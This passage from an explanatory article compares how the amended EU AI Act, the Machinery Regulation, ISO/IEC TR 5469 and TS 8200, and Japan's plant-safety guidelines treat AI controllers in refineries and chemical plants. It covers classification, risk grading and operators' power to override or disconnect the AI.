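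When an AI is classified by its provider's purpose, a program that only ever stops a pump may have to meet strict rules that don't apply to an optimiser that can push a reactor to the edge of its range every day. A supplier to a waterworks might leave out a protective feature so that it can still describe its product as solely an optimiser. Suppliers who advertise safety benefits also risk coming under the strict rules. For example, the oil company ENEOS and Preferred Networks expect their AI controller in Japan to reduce equipment trouble caused by human mistakes, according to the summary by the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes. If they sold it to a European gas supplier with that promise, they could hardly present it as purely an optimiser.

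One duty in the amended Act does apply to the ordinary optimiser. Providers and deployers of any AI system must take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who use it. The earlier wording was stricter and required them to ensure sufficient literacy. A chemical plant in Europe that uses such an optimiser must therefore take some steps to teach its operators about the AI, but the Act does not require it to give them a stop button or the powers in Article 14.

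### Dates now in force, and the Machinery Regulation

The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. They delayed the rules for high-risk systems in Annex III, including critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. The rules for AI in products under the safety laws in Section A of Annex I apply from 2 August 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The European Union gave late technical standards as one reason for the changes. Until those dates, a plant can use Article 14 as a design guide, but no authority can enforce it.

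The EU's Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027 and replaces the Machinery Directive of 2006, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational risks in Europe. The amendments to the AI Act moved the regulation from Section A to Section B of the Act's Annex I, so the Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. The European Commission has to write corresponding requirements into the Machinery Regulation by 2 August 2028.

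In a process plant this mostly concerns individual machines, such as a compressor sold with an AI that stops it before it damages itself or injures someone. From January 2027 that compressor must meet the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements, but the specific AI requirements may not apply until a year and a half later. A buyer who wants the powers in Article 14 in the meantime should write them into the purchase contract. An optimiser in the DCS that sends the compressor a new speed would not become a safety component just because it controls a machine.

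### How ISO and IEC classify AI by its role in safety

The EU classifies an AI by its provider's intention. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, instead distinguishes uses of AI by their relation to a *safety function*, such as the reactor's trip:

| Relation | On the example reactor |
|---|---|
| AI forms part of the safety function | A neural network decides when to trip the reactor |
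| A safety function without AI protects equipment that AI controls | The AI writes set points, and the conventional trip acts at 275 °C |
| AI helps engineers to develop the safety function | The AI drafts the trip logic, and engineers check it before loading it |

Closed-loop AI for set points belongs in the second row, an arrangement that the independence rules of IEC 61511 already support.

The same program can move between rows without any change to its code. Suppose the AI also cuts the feed at 266 °C when it detects a possible pump failure. As long as the trip alone meets the accident target, this is an extra precaution. But if the plant counts the AI's action as a protection layer to justify a weaker trip, the AI becomes part of a safety function and needs much stronger evidence. A review should therefore check what the risk calculation assumes about the AI, as well as how the supplier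 describes it.

TR 5469 contains no binding requirements. The certification company Nemko's *ISO/IEC TR 5469* describes it as informative guidance and a foundation for the TS 22440 series, which is to have separate parts for requirements, guidance and examples. The German standards body DIN's *Artificial intelligence* lists the first part as a project, for use together with existing functional safety standards. In a process plant, that part would therefore supplement IEC 61511 rather than replace it. The comment period on a committee draft of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3* closed on 11 April 2026.

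Another ISO/IEC document, TS 8200 (2024), addresses the operator's problem more directly. Sharma and Pursiainen say it covers observing the AI, transferring control, reacting to uncertainty and verifying that people can control the system. They conclude that more autonomy is acceptable only where people can monitor the AI, interrupt it and take control in time.

### Japan's guidelines for plants

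Japan's ministries wrote for refineries and chemical plants in particular. In their *Guidelines on Assessment of AI Reliability in the Field of Plant Safety* (2021), the same Liaison Council grades how carefully a company must develop an AI. The grade depends on the harm a wrong output could do and on how much a person stands between the AI and the plant. In simplified form:

| Worst result of a wrong output | AI's value goes directly to the plant | A person confirms the AI's decision | AI only informs a person's decision |
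|---|---|---|---|
| Death, or direct damage of ¥100 million or more | Full assessment | Full assessment | Full assessment |
| Injury needing treatment, or ¥10 million or more | Full assessment | Full assessment | 0.2 |
| Scratches, or less than ¥10 million | Full assessment | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| No injury and insignificant damage | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A higher number means stricter requirements for the training data, the model, testing and maintenance. "Full assessment" means engineers must either work out the required safety integrity level (SIL) under the functional safety standards or change the design. They may never assign the AI more than SIL 1, the lowest level.

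Engineers may take independent shutdown systems into account when they choose the row. Suppose the example reactor's trip reliably prevents injury, but each trip costs ¥5 million in cleaning and repairs. That puts the AI in the third row. If it only informs the operator, its grade is 0.1. If the operator only confirms its decision, perhaps by pressing an accept button, the grade is 0.2. If the same software writes the set point directly, it needs a full assessment. The table therefore supports treating a move from advisory to closed-loop AI as a major change, even if nobody alters the software.

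If the trip also kept the damage insignificant, the grade would be 0 in every column. A dependable trip can therefore reduce the demands on the AI more than a person's approval can. This is sensible, because people in experiments often accepted advice without checking it. The third row gives people more credit, since it lowers the requirement on the AI when there is a confirmation step, without any test of whether operators notice wrong values.

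The Yokkaichi AI moved to the table's first column when it stopped advising operators and began moving the valves itself. Its grade would still be 0 if the interlocks keep any damage from a wrong valve position insignificant. Otherwise, the closed-loop stage needed a new assessment. The controller from ENEOS and Preferred Networks was in the first column from the start.

An *external safety mechanism*, which corrects or blocks the AI's output, can lower the grade by one step, for example from 0.2 to 0.1. A permitted set-point range might qualify, but only if engineers develop it using functional safety methods and keep it active at all times. Yokogawa's default setting would not qualify because it exempts programs from the range.

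The guidelines from the Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes explicitly exclude operators' procedures, cyber security and methods for managing the changes that follow from installing an AI. A company could follow them completely and still have no rule for when an operator should take over.

### Agreement between the texts, and the questions they leave open

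Under both the joint guidance and Article 14, people must be able to remove an AI from control, and the process must remain safe when they do. TR 5469 and the Japanese guidelines describe conventional safety systems that protect a process from its AI. The Japanese guidelines are more permissive than the joint guidance about AI inside a safety function, because they allow machine learning up to SIL 1. But they date from 2021, before anyone proposed running a plant with a language model, and the warning in the joint guidance is mainly about language models.

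The joint guidance, Article 14 and the Japanese guidelines leave several questions about the operator's authority unanswered:

- *How long does an override last?* Article 14 lets the operator replace 258 °C with 252 °C. It does not forbid the AI to write 258 °C again two minutes later.
- *Does the operator have to ask first?* A supplier can provide a working stop button while the employer's procedure requires a phone call before anyone presses it. The texts also give no protection to an operator whose override turns out to be expensive.
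- *How much time must a takeover leave?* A stop control is of little use if the AI hands over the reactor one minute before the trip.
- *How skilled must the operator be?* The agencies warn that people lose manual skills when they rely on AI, and they recommend training. They set no pass mark, hours of manual running or refresher interval.
- *How far may the operator depart from the AI's value?* The power to override an AI cannot sensibly include a right to enter 270 °C on a reactor with a permitted maximum of 260 °C, but Article 14 does not mention the plant's own limits.

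The wording of the joint guidance could also lead operators to confuse an override with a bypass. If a plant copies the phrase "bypass the AI" into its procedures, an operator may see the same word on two buttons, one that rejects a set point and one that disables a trip. The plant should call the first action "disconnect AI" and keep "bypass" for protective functions.
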